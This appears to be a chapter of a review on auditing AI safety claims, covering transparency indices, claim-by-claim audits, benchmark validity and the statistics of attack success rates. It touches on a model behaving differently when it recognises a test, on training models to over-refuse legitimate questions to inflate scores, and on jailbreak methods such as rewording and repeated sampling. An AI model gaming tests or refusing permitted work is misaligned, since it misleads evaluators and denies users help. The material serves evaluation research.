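Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared what developers publish at release with what appears afterwards. They collected 186 release reports and 183 later sources, of which 152 came entirely from third parties. They scored each one from 0 to 3 on seven topics, including bias, sensitive content, privacy and environmental costs. A score of 0 meant nothing on the topic, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 a result with enough detail to interpret.

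Developers' reports averaged 0.72, less than a vague mention per topic, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.62. Part of this gap comes from the method. The researchers searched for third-party papers and leaderboards on each topic, so almost all the work they found was bound to contain a real evaluation of it, whereas a developer's report got a zero for every topic it left out. The comparison shows that outsiders who study bias describe their tests well, but not that the average model gets thorough outside scrutiny. The researchers note that third parties concentrate on famous models from the US and China.

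The decline within individual companies is harder to explain away. Meta, for example, scored 3 on bias for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but 1 for Llama 4 in April 2025. The researchers also interviewed people at AI developers. One said that evaluations get done if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies don't report their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad.

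The scores cover social impact and leave out most of what the large labs call safety. Anthropic averaged 0.51 and Meta 1.18, but the researchers excluded areas such as biological weapons, which Anthropic covers at length in its system cards. They also checked only whether a report contained an evaluation and how fully the report described it, not the quality of the evaluation.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

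The best-known survey of companies is an annual index by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their flagship model. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

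Only part of the 17-point fall reflects companies becoming more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, reports that the team changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%, and companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. AI21 Labs did become less open, disclosing its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

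Only 15 of the 100 indicators belong to the index's groups on risks and mitigations. Most of the others cover training data, computing power, distribution and use, so a low total doesn't mean that a company hides its safety tests. One risk indicator is for whether the developer evaluated the model's risks before release and published the results at launch. A separate one is for whether it published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the evaluation. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to do the first but often give too little detail for the second.

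Open weights don't guarantee open documentation either. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although anyone can download their models.

### Why the numbers disagree

xAI's scores differ widely between the two surveys that score companies overall. Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100, while Mamirov and colleagues gave it about 80%, among the best in their survey. Mamirov and colleagues used an automated system they built, which searches the web for documentation on a model, has three language models grade what it finds, and takes the majority verdict. Running it on 50 models cost less than $3 in total.

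Both could be right. In the automated system, 45% of the points are for safety evaluation and critical risks, on which xAI publishes a fair amount, while the index has 34 indicators just for inputs such as data and computing power. The versions may also differ. The index covered Grok 3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), while Mamirov and colleagues discuss the later Grok 4.1. Mamirov and colleagues say they validated their system by running it on many types of model, which shows that it can handle varied documents but doesn't show that its grades match those of a careful human reader.

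For Hugging Face cards, the figures line up with how easy each test was to pass.

| Survey | Sample | What counted | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 usable projects | Text about risks, without placeholders | 2.2% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 7,092 projects with known size and public training data | Same | 7.9% |
| Puhlfürß and colleagues | 10 praised or trending cards | A description of safety measures | 1 of 10 |
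| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards of varied types | Any mention of safety evaluation | About 65% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models | Safety-related keywords | 75.2% |

These figures cannot show whether documentation improved between 2024 and 2026, because no two teams applied the same test to comparable samples. The surveys consistently found that developers document how a model works more fully than how it might do harm, and that many developers who mention a risk say nothing more about it. The automated grades show the same pattern even for well-known models. The 50 models lost 148 of the 200 points available for information about deceptive behaviour (4 points per model).

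### One disclaimer, five counts

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier, writes only this about safety: "Like all language models, Heron may generate offensive content. Please use it responsibly."

Chae and colleagues would count the card because their list includes "offensive", under information security. Chakraborti and colleagues would also count it if the sentence were in the risk section, since the developer wrote the sentence and it isn't one of the placeholders they removed. Mamirov and colleagues would presumably grade it "mentioned only". It would score 1 point for sensitive content on the scale Reuel and colleagues used. It would clearly fail only the index's indicator for risk evaluation, because the developer reports no evaluation.

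But the disclaimer is true of almost every chatbot, whether it produces offensive content in one conversation in a million or one in ten. If the developer also claimed that Heron was safe for schools, the disclaimer would give a head teacher no reason to believe that claim.

Suppose the developer replaces the disclaimer with "Heron refused 470 of the 500 prompts in test X." This is a measured result that someone could check, but it contains none of the listed keywords, so a card with only this sentence would no longer be counted in the 75.2%. Chae and colleagues recognize that vague disclaimers are a problem, and their proposed safety card template has a space for this kind of result.

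## Claims checked one by one against their evidence

In a claim audit, researchers pull individual claims out of documents and grade the support for each. This can show how many developers back up what they write about safety, while a survey of model cards can show only how many write about it. In one audit of 412 claims, about a quarter of the safety claims were well supported and slightly more were unsubstantiated. The larger studies of research papers cover machine learning in general. Some researchers argue that the field also makes the opposite mistake of claiming too little.

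### From sentences to grades

An auditor first has to decide what counts as a claim. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) used software to pull 178 candidate statements from the sections of the Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 system cards on mental health and self-harm, harmful and violent content, and fairness. Three of the researchers then independently applied a list of rules to the statements. Statements about the model's behaviour, results or training counted as claims, but future plans and descriptions of tests without results did not. Only 56 statements qualified.

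Different rules for counting claims would have given a different total. Moshood and colleagues report that, in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) found 74 claims in the GPT-5 system card alone.

A rule can also give different results for the same evidence, depending on how the developer presents it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of claims that a compressed model is almost as good as the original, covers six cards from one publisher with essentially the same evidence. Some state the claim in a sentence, while others make it only through figures in a table. A rule that searches for particular words finds only the claims made in sentences. The audit isn't about safety, but the keyword count by Chae and colleagues has the same weakness.

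The auditor then has to decide what counts as support. Suppose the card for Heron, the invented model from earlier, contains this sentence: "Heron reliably refuses harmful requests, and outside experts found that it gives no meaningful help with weapons." Further down, the card reports 470 refusals out of 500 on test X but gives no details of the experts' work.

A careful auditor would split the sentence into two claims, since either half could be true without the other. The first half is partly supported, because the test result is relevant but much narrower than the wording. The card gives no evidence for the second half, so that half is unsubstantiated. Treating the sentence as one claim would give the card a single grade and slightly change every percentage in the audit.

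How far the auditor looks for evidence also matters. An auditor who reads only EleutherAI's model card would have to call its claim about tampering unsubstantiated, because the results of the attacks are in the paper.

Finally, other people grade the same claims. The share of claims on which they agree can be misleading, because two graders who each call nearly everything "partly supported" will agree most of the time by chance. Researchers therefore use a statistic called kappa:

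κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of claims on which the graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two graders agree on 80 claims out of 100 and would agree on 50 by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. Kappa is 1 when the graders agree on every claim and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Moshood and colleagues had three trained graders work from written rules, and measured their agreement with a version of the score for three graders. The graders agreed most on which statements were claims (0.912) and whether prompting the model could test them (0.856). They agreed less on which prompts tested which claims (0.637), and least on whether a harmful answer would count against a given claim (0.457).

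### How often claims have support

Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance* (2026), graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 reports from HELM, a project that runs many language models through the same tests. The three-point scale follows principles from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The middle column in the table below is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

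| Claims | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims only | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Safety claims did worse than the other kinds. One likely reason is that accuracy claims usually come with a score, while there is no standard test for safety. The HELM reports may also raise the overall figure, since they exist to publish test results.

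Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% around the overall 38.1%, calculated by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the same data and measuring how much the percentage varies. A textbook formula for 412 unrelated claims gives almost the same interval (33.4% to 42.8%). But these claims come from 92 documents, four or five from each, and a developer who supports one claim carefully probably supports the next one carefully too, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. It is larger still for the safety claims, which are only some of the 412. Both safety percentages are consistent with a group of as few as 57 claims, and in a group that small, the true value behind the 26.3% could be anywhere from about 17% to 39%.

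Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check* (2026), audited a smaller set of documents, with more emphasis on the companies that build large models. The audit covered 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Chaudhury used a six-part rubric to judge whether an outsider could check each claim with only the information released alongside it. Only 13 claims (21%) were directly verifiable. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to what a checker would need, and Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard to address them. The claims cover performance and reliability as well as safety, so the 21% isn't a rate for safety claims alone.

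An outsider could directly check 13 of the 61 claims, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 13% to 33%. This interval assumes the claims are unrelated. If each document supplies *m* claims and the grades within a document have a correlation of ρ, then *n* claims carry as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) unrelated ones. With *m* at about 3.8, a correlation of 0.3, chosen for illustration, would reduce the 61 claims to the equivalent of about 33 and widen the interval to roughly 11% to 38%. Even at 38%, an outsider could not directly check most of the claims.

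Neither interval accounts for how the claims were chosen. If the GPT-5 system card alone contains 74 claims, then the 61 taken from 16 documents are probably a selection. An auditor who favored bold claims would find a smaller share supported than one who took every tenth sentence.

### Supported is different from checkable

The 26% and the 21% measure different things, though both researchers write about verifiability. Mahule graded how well the evidence supported a claim, while Chaudhury asked whether someone else could repeat the check.

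Whether outsiders can rerun a test is separate from whether its results support the claim. Heron's developer might publish every prompt, setting and answer from test X and then conclude that Heron is safe in all languages. Anyone could rerun the test, but the conclusion would still be unsupported. A careful trial with weapons experts can support a developer's claim even if outsiders can't rerun it because the questions have to stay secret.

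The reproducibility test is also demanding by the field's normal standards. In Evaluation Cards' *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, a public collection of benchmark results on all sorts of abilities, only 22% of results include every relevant detail of the setup. The details most often missing are the limit on output length and the settings for how the model picks its words. The 22% rate isn't directly comparable with Chaudhury's, because it counts test results rather than claims. But it suggests that much of what Chaudhury found is ordinary sloppy reporting, and that companies could score 21% without being especially secretive about safety.

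### Testing the claims

Moshood and colleagues went beyond the documents and tested the claims they had extracted against the models themselves.

Only 29 of the 56 claims could be tested by sending prompts to the model. Another 18 concerned internal behaviour or a testing process that outsiders can't observe or repeat, and 6 concerned a single component, such as a filter. No prompt could have settled the remaining 3. The testable share was much higher for Claude Opus 4.8 (20 of 31 claims) than for GPT-5.5 (9 of 25).

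For 11 of the testable claims, a harmful answer would be evidence against the claim. The researchers took 97 requests from SORRY-Bench, a public set of requests that models should refuse. Claude refused 94 and GPT-5.5 refused 93. The researchers then used software to reword the requests in 1,836 ways and sent the reworded versions to both models. The requests covered 9 of the 11 claims, and the researchers found at least one counterexample for 6 of those 9.

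The two-thirds failure rate rests on very few answers. Four of the six contradicted claims are about how Claude handles mental health and self-harm, and the paper's tables show only one confirmed harmful answer from Claude in that area, which counted against all four. Claude gave six confirmed harmful answers to requests about violence and other harmful content, but none counted against a claim because the prompts didn't match either of the two claims the researchers were testing there.

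A fifth contradiction depends on taking a sentence out of context. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8 "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs" while discussing its results on BBQ, a test of bias in question answering. Claude had supplied a list of ethnic slurs in reply to a reworded request, and the researchers counted this as a counterexample. They acknowledge the context but argue that the sentence makes a general claim. Most readers would probably take it as a comment on the BBQ results, though Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by adding "on this test".

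The effect of a counterexample depends on how the claim is worded. One harmful answer refutes a claim that a model never gives them, but does little to weaken a claim that it usually refuses. If the claim is that the model occasionally complies, readers should expect some harmful answers, and Moshood and colleagues rightly don't count these against it.

### Overstatement in research papers

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a tool that scores how far the claims in a paper's abstract and introduction go beyond the evidence in the rest of the paper. They used 872 papers on machine learning in general, submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two of the field's main conferences. They included only papers that every reviewer had given the same overall score, to limit the effect of quirky reviewers.

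Eight language models picked out the sentences in which authors state their own contributions, which gave 10,641 claims, about 12 per paper. The models then searched the body of each paper for text, figures and tables that supported each claim, and scored the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). They scored each claim once from the paper alone and again with each peer review. The researchers trained smaller models on these scores to do the same job.

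In one demonstration, a claim from a published paper on how models represent sentences was rewritten at several strengths while the evidence stayed the same. A version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85 because the paper contains experiments but no formal proof. A version that began "Our observations suggest" and made a more modest point scored 0.1.

The scores look reasonable at the extremes, but human checking was limited. Two evaluators with PhD-level training each rated 30 claims, and their ratings agreed with the automated ones at 0.62 on a measure similar to kappa. The scores from the best of the trained models differed from other language models' scores by 0.153 on average. An error of that size could turn a score of 0.2 into 0.35, so the tool can separate a wild claim from a careful one but shouldn't be used to rank two middling ones. James and colleagues say that a high score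 should lead a person to look more closely and shouldn't be a reason to reject a paper.

James and colleagues describe how the scores are distributed but don't give a percentage of overstated claims, which would depend heavily on the score they chose as the cutoff. The tool also doesn't assess the quality of a paper's evidence. If researchers tested a defence against a weak attack and described the result accurately, their claim would score close to 0 even if the defence would fail against any competent attacker.

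Automated graders can also be too lenient. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, tested a language model that checked whether claims could be traced to their sources. The model accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable claims. Those papers aren't about safety either, but an audit of safety claims that used a similar grader with no human checks would probably be too favourable.

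### "State of the art"

Machine-learning researchers often claim that a method is the state of the art, meaning the best available. At major conferences, the share of papers that say so in their abstracts is frequently above 30%, according to *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026). The evidence is normally the highest average score on a collection of tests. Oh asked how often a higher average also meant that a model was better in the ways readers would assume.

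Suppose model A beats model B by 20 points on one test and loses to it by 2 points on each of four others. A's average is 2.4 points higher, even though B wins four of the five tests. B would have the higher average if the organisers dropped the one test that A won.

Oh compared every pair of top models on ten public leaderboards, covering language, images, speech, video, tables of data and forecasting. A comparison failed if the model with the better average won on 60% of the tests or fewer, if its lead was very small compared with how much it varied from test to test, or if removing 20% of the tests or fewer would erase the lead. Of the 1,702 comparisons, 891 (52%) failed at least one of these checks.

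Failure rates ranged from 39% on the general knowledge test MMLU to 75% on one of the forecasting leaderboards. Most comparisons passed on both leaderboards for general language models, so the figure of "more than half" depends quite a lot on areas that have little to do with chatbots. On MMLU, though, failures were most common among the top ten models, which is where people make claims about the state of the art.

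Oh tested leaderboard positions, not sentences from papers, and nobody had made a specific claim about most of the 1,702 pairs, so the 52% is not the share of state-of-the-art claims that lack support. The checks would still suit safety comparisons well. A developer who calls a new model "safer" because it refuses more harmful requests on average could easily report how many categories of harm it improved on, and whether one category accounts for the whole gain.

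### Caution added by GPT models

Researchers increasingly use AI models to revise their papers, and some of these models change how strong the claims are. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers written before ChatGPT existed and asked 12 models to revise each one to hold up under peer review. The models saw only the paragraph and a note on which part of the paper it came from.

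OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted another 7.9%, for example by writing that the results did not establish the authors' explanation. No other model retracted more than 1%. In paragraphs analysing results, Astra added 1.3 qualifications per 100 words that had no basis in the text it was given, compared with 0.04 in the originals. None of the models did this when the researchers asked only for polishing, but a request for scientific accuracy was enough to cause it, even with no mention of reviewers.

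Two PhD students compared Astra's versions with the full papers to see whether the caution was justified. Most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were of no use to a careful reader. The retractions are therefore some evidence that peer-reviewed papers contain overclaims, though 20 papers are too few for a reliable estimate of how many.

The extra qualifications could cause problems for audits. AI reviewers gave the rewritten paragraphs higher scores, and removing only the qualifications lowered those scores. In a small study, human readers found the same rewrites harder to read. A developer could run a model card through Astra and get a much more cautious card backed by the same evidence, and an automated auditor might well score it higher.

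### Claiming too little, and overstating danger

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) argues that language technology researchers had reacted to hype by understating what their systems could do. Its central example is a 2017 study in which small additions to a passage fooled systems that answered questions about it. The best system in that study scored 39 on the harder version of the test, and a 2019 model scored 69. Researchers were still citing the 2017 result years later as evidence of a weakness in current systems.

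Slow publication adds to the problem. Bowman drew ten papers at random from a 2021 conference track on analysing models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, which was released in 2018.

Bowman also criticised test sets made up of questions that a particular model had got wrong. If a model makes any errors, someone can collect enough of them to build a test on which it scores zero, but that score doesn't measure how often the model fails in general. An attack success rate has the same problem if the prompts were chosen because they had worked on that model before.

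His main worry was that underclaiming would backfire. A company that can see its system working has little reason to listen to researchers who say it doesn't, and may then ignore the same researchers when they correctly warn that the system is biased. Researchers who underestimate current systems will also be badly prepared for stronger ones.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) provides newer evidence that studies lag behind the technology. It identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that tested language models in applied fields such as medicine, law and education. The typical paper used models that scored 10.45 points below the best available at the time on a scale that combines many capability tests. That gap is about a third larger than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The paper also estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in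 general rather than about the models tested.

The size of the lag is less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text gave a test date, so the researchers estimated it for most of the others. For the 746 papers with a stated date and a score on the scale, the lag was just 3.52 points. The estimated dates may exaggerate the lag, or authors who state their test dates may also tend to choose newer models.

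Most of these papers are not about safety, but underclaiming about capability can lead to overclaiming about safety, because saying that a model can't do something also implies that it is less dangerous. Researchers would make both errors if they tested an old model, found that it couldn't help with a weapons task, and concluded that no AI could.

People can overstate danger too. When Moshood and colleagues sent their reworded requests to the two models, automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model seemed to switch from refusing to complying. People who read all 312 confirmed only 19. In 159 of them, the rewording had removed the harmful intent, and in many others the model hadn't really complied. The automated count was therefore about 16 times the confirmed count. The researchers did not look for harmful answers that the judges had missed, so 19 may be somewhat low.

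In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues made a broader complaint about research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. They compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers relied heavily on anecdotes and too readily saw human traits in animals. One well-documented case is still enough to show that a behaviour is possible, which is worth knowing early if the danger is serious. But a single transcript can't show how often a model behaves this way, or whether it would do so without a prompt that pushed it in that direction. To support either claim, researchers need repeated runs and a comparison with the push removed.

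## What a test score can support

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier, concludes from "Heron refused 470 of the 500 requests in test X" that "Heron is safe, and safer than its rivals". To support that conclusion, test X has to measure safety, the rivals' scores have to be comparable, the sample has to be large and varied enough, and the grader has to have counted correctly. The conclusion can still be wrong if Heron behaves differently when it recognises a test.

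### Whether a refusal test measures safety

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives three questions for checking claims about AI, which Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) puts in plain words for policymakers: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? The match depends partly on whether the claim is about a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as the refusal rate on test X, or a construct, which they can only infer, such as safety. The further the claim goes beyond the measurement, the more evidence the developer needs to connect them.

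| Claim about Heron | What the developer needs besides the 470 refusals |
|---|---|
| "Heron refused 94% of the requests in test X" | Nothing, if the count is right |
| "Heron refuses about 94% of the harmful requests users send" | Evidence that test X resembles those requests or predicts how Heron handles them |
| "Heron is safe" | The same, plus evidence that refusing such requests is most of what makes a model safe |

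Salaudeen and colleagues sort the connecting evidence into five types of validity, which they take from psychological testing.

Content validity is how well a test covers the relevant cases. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 143 of the safety tests it reviewed (68%) use only isolated, single exchanges, as test X does. A test can also include cases that don't belong. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from a large study of jailbreaks. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one prompt, was borderline for seven and was clearly allowed for two. A model could therefore lose points on such prompts for being helpful.

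A test score has criterion validity if it agrees with a trusted standard or predicts later results. Heron's developer could check whether models that score well on test X give fewer harmful answers to real users. A lab that runs its own chatbot could collect data on those answers, but a developer that only releases weights mostly couldn't.

Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure, is the hardest type to establish for safety. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked at four sets of harmful requests used by HELM's safety leaderboard. The average pass rate on three of them was between 92% and 94%. Almost every model passed almost every item, so scores on those sets barely distinguished the models.

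The fourth set was HarmBench, where the pass rate was 67%. The researchers tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain which of 81 models passed which of 398 items. They fitted statistical models to 80% of the results and used them to predict the rest. The prediction error was 0.322 for the best version with one tendency and 0.258 for a version with three, which covered direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. The finding applies to this group of 81 models, but it means two models with the same HarmBench score can differ a lot in what they refuse. Of HarmBench's 400 original items, 100 ask for copyrighted text, so a model could lose up to 25 points without giving anyone dangerous help.

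Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, compared how five safety tests rank 13 open models. If the tests measure privacy, for example, two tests' privacy rankings should agree more than one test's rankings for privacy and fraud. Only four of ten categories of harm met this standard, all narrowly. For fraud, the average correlation between tests was 0.842, against 0.813 between fraud and other categories within a test. For privacy, the figures were 0.290 and 0.685, so a model's privacy ranking depended heavily on the test. With 13 models, the analysis is exploratory, as the researchers say, but the privacy gap is large.

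The names of tests can hide these problems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) groups SORRY-Bench and SG-Bench as refusal tests. The SORRY-Bench paper uses the term "safety refusal", while the SG-Bench paper uses "LLM safety". A developer who quotes the second description moves from a criterion (refusal) to a construct (safety).

External validity is whether a result holds in other settings. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's failure rate on harmful requests was eleven times higher through the API than on the website.

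The fifth type, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people act on the score. If Heron's developer releases only models that score above 95% on test X, its engineers have a strong incentive to train the model to refuse more. The easiest way to do that is to make it refuse legitimate questions too, which would raise the score without making users any safer.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

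Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a fair comparison of attack success rates. The two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). Comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year survival rate, for example, would fail the first condition.

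Giving two methods different numbers of tries is the clearest way to break the first condition. In one published comparison, a new attack method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an established one on 31%. The researchers collected 392 answers to each request for the new method, used a scoring model to pick the most harmful one, and counted a success if that answer was harmful. They collected only one answer to each request for the established method. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on each try, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 independent tries is 98%, so we can't tell from these figures whether the new method is better.

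Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repeated tries alone would produce a harmful answer. They took 160 requests from the jailbreak study, which had tested 17 attack methods with about 50 tries each. They sent each request unaltered to Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in that study, and sampled 50 answers. At least one answer was harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on that model, and most had stayed below 60%. The two teams used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable either. Still, a researcher who claims that a method gets past a model's defences should first show that it succeeds on more requests than sending each one unaltered 50 times.

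Differences between prompts also make scores hard to compare. In the same jailbreak study, some categories, including adult content, had success rates of 80% to 94% before anyone applied an attack. The adult-content prompts are easy to answer innocently (one asks for tips on using adult dating apps), so the high rate doesn't show that the models are especially unsafe on this subject. Nobody had matched the difficulty of the prompts across categories, so a higher rate for adult content than for hate speech is little evidence of which is the bigger weakness.

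The choice of grader can change which model appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a rule-based grader judged the results. When ChatGPT graded them, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured the effect of graders more systematically. They split each of their five tests into its prompts and its scorer (the grading model, its instructions and its scale) and ran all 25 combinations. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded the same answers. The table shows the results for the prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions test.

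| Scorer | What it looks for | Share of the same answers it marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | About 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Help that breaks a written policy | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

A developer could report that its models gave unsafe answers 97% of the time or 12% of the time, depending on which scorer it used to grade the same answers. For 8 of the 13 models in the study, changing the scorer moved the result more than changing the prompts did.

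The rankings were more stable at the ends than in the middle. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, whichever prompts and scorer the researchers used. They excluded the ForbiddenQuestions scorer from this comparison because it marks nearly everything unsafe. A model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. I would put some trust in a claim that a model is much safer than the rest, but very little in a claim that it is the fifth safest.

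Using the same prompts, number of attempts and grader doesn't guarantee that an older and a newer model's scores are comparable. If only the newer model saw the test questions during training, the test measures something different for each model.

### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose Heron's developer runs a new test and finds no failures at all. If Heron's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

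*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so the answer is about 3/*n*, the rule of three from earlier. At any higher failure rate, the test would have shown at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Independent tests with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99%, or about 1 in 100 |
| 520 | 0.57%, or 1 in 174 |
| 2,100 | 0.14%, or 1 in 701 |
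| 3,000 | 0.10%, or about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or about 1 in 10,000 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520 of them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed eight test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 tests. Even with a perfect score and independent tests, none of the eight could support a claim that a model fails less than once in 1,000 requests.

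Kaur still sees some value in safety tests. A model that fails on 1% of requests would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. But a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would pass 59% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would pass 95% of the time. A clean result on a few hundred prompts is therefore useful for ruling out common failures, but it is almost no evidence against rare ones, which matter most for requests about weapons.

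Comparing two models takes even more data. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% failure rate. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on AI benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

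#### Repeated tries

A low failure rate per try can sound much safer than it is, because users can try again. If each try has an independent 1% chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the rate per try would have to be about 1 in 10,000. The developer would then need 30,000 tests without a failure, rather than 300.

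The 63% figure assumes that every request has the same 1% chance of succeeding. If 1% of requests always succeed and the others never do, repeating a randomly chosen request 100 times succeeds only 1% of the time. Real models fall somewhere between these cases, as the attacks on Fable 5.1's coding scenarios showed.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to each of four small open models 20 times, with different random seeds and randomness settings. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got different results across the 20 tries, such as a refusal on one and a partial answer on another. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single try matched the most common result 92.5% of the time. Instability varied by topic, with 89% of the 112 requests for copyrighted text highly unstable and none of the 15 about self-harm. One try per request may give a decent average,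 but it can't show which requests the model would eventually answer.

#### Tests that aren't independent

Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates. If Heron refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next version too, so the second refusal adds less information. Suppose 300 prompts come from 12 templates, 25 from each, with a correlation of 0.1 within a template. They carry about as much information as 88 independent prompts, by the same correction that reduced Chaudhury's 61 claims to the equivalent of 33. The highest plausible failure rate after a test with no failures therefore rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is only approximate, but the correction always raises the bound.

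Anthropic's card for Claude 2 gives exact test results but omits the share of responses that were bad, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive individual responses. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and found four for which the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an interval of about 0.3% to 3.1%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number that were bad. If each of the four prompts produced one bad response, the rate per response was 0.24%. If all five responses to each were bad, it was 1.2%.

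When an expert sends a model 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one test because the messages aren't independent. The campaign's value depends on how well it separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose it finds a serious failure in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result is then nine times as likely for an acceptable model as for a dangerous one. If the campaign instead finds failures in 85% of acceptable models, a clean result is only 1.5 times as likely. To estimate how often the campaign finds failures in dangerous models, a lab can run it on a model that it knows has the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, labs routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers catch them.

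#### Tests that aren't representative

Running more tests doesn't support a safety claim about cases the tests don't cover. Heron could pass 30,000 prompts in English and still fail on every harmful request in Welsh.

Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 messages that real people had sent to chatbots. By two measures, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This is limited evidence against the tests, because most people aren't trying to get harmful help, and a safety test should resemble the messages of those who are. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody outside the labs can check whether the test prompts resemble them.

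### Correcting a rate for the grader's mistakes

The calculations above take every verdict as correct, but the grader is usually another language model, and it makes two kinds of mistake. Its true positive rate is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The observed rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

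observed = true positive rate × actual rate + false positive rate × (1 − actual rate)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

actual rate = (observed − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

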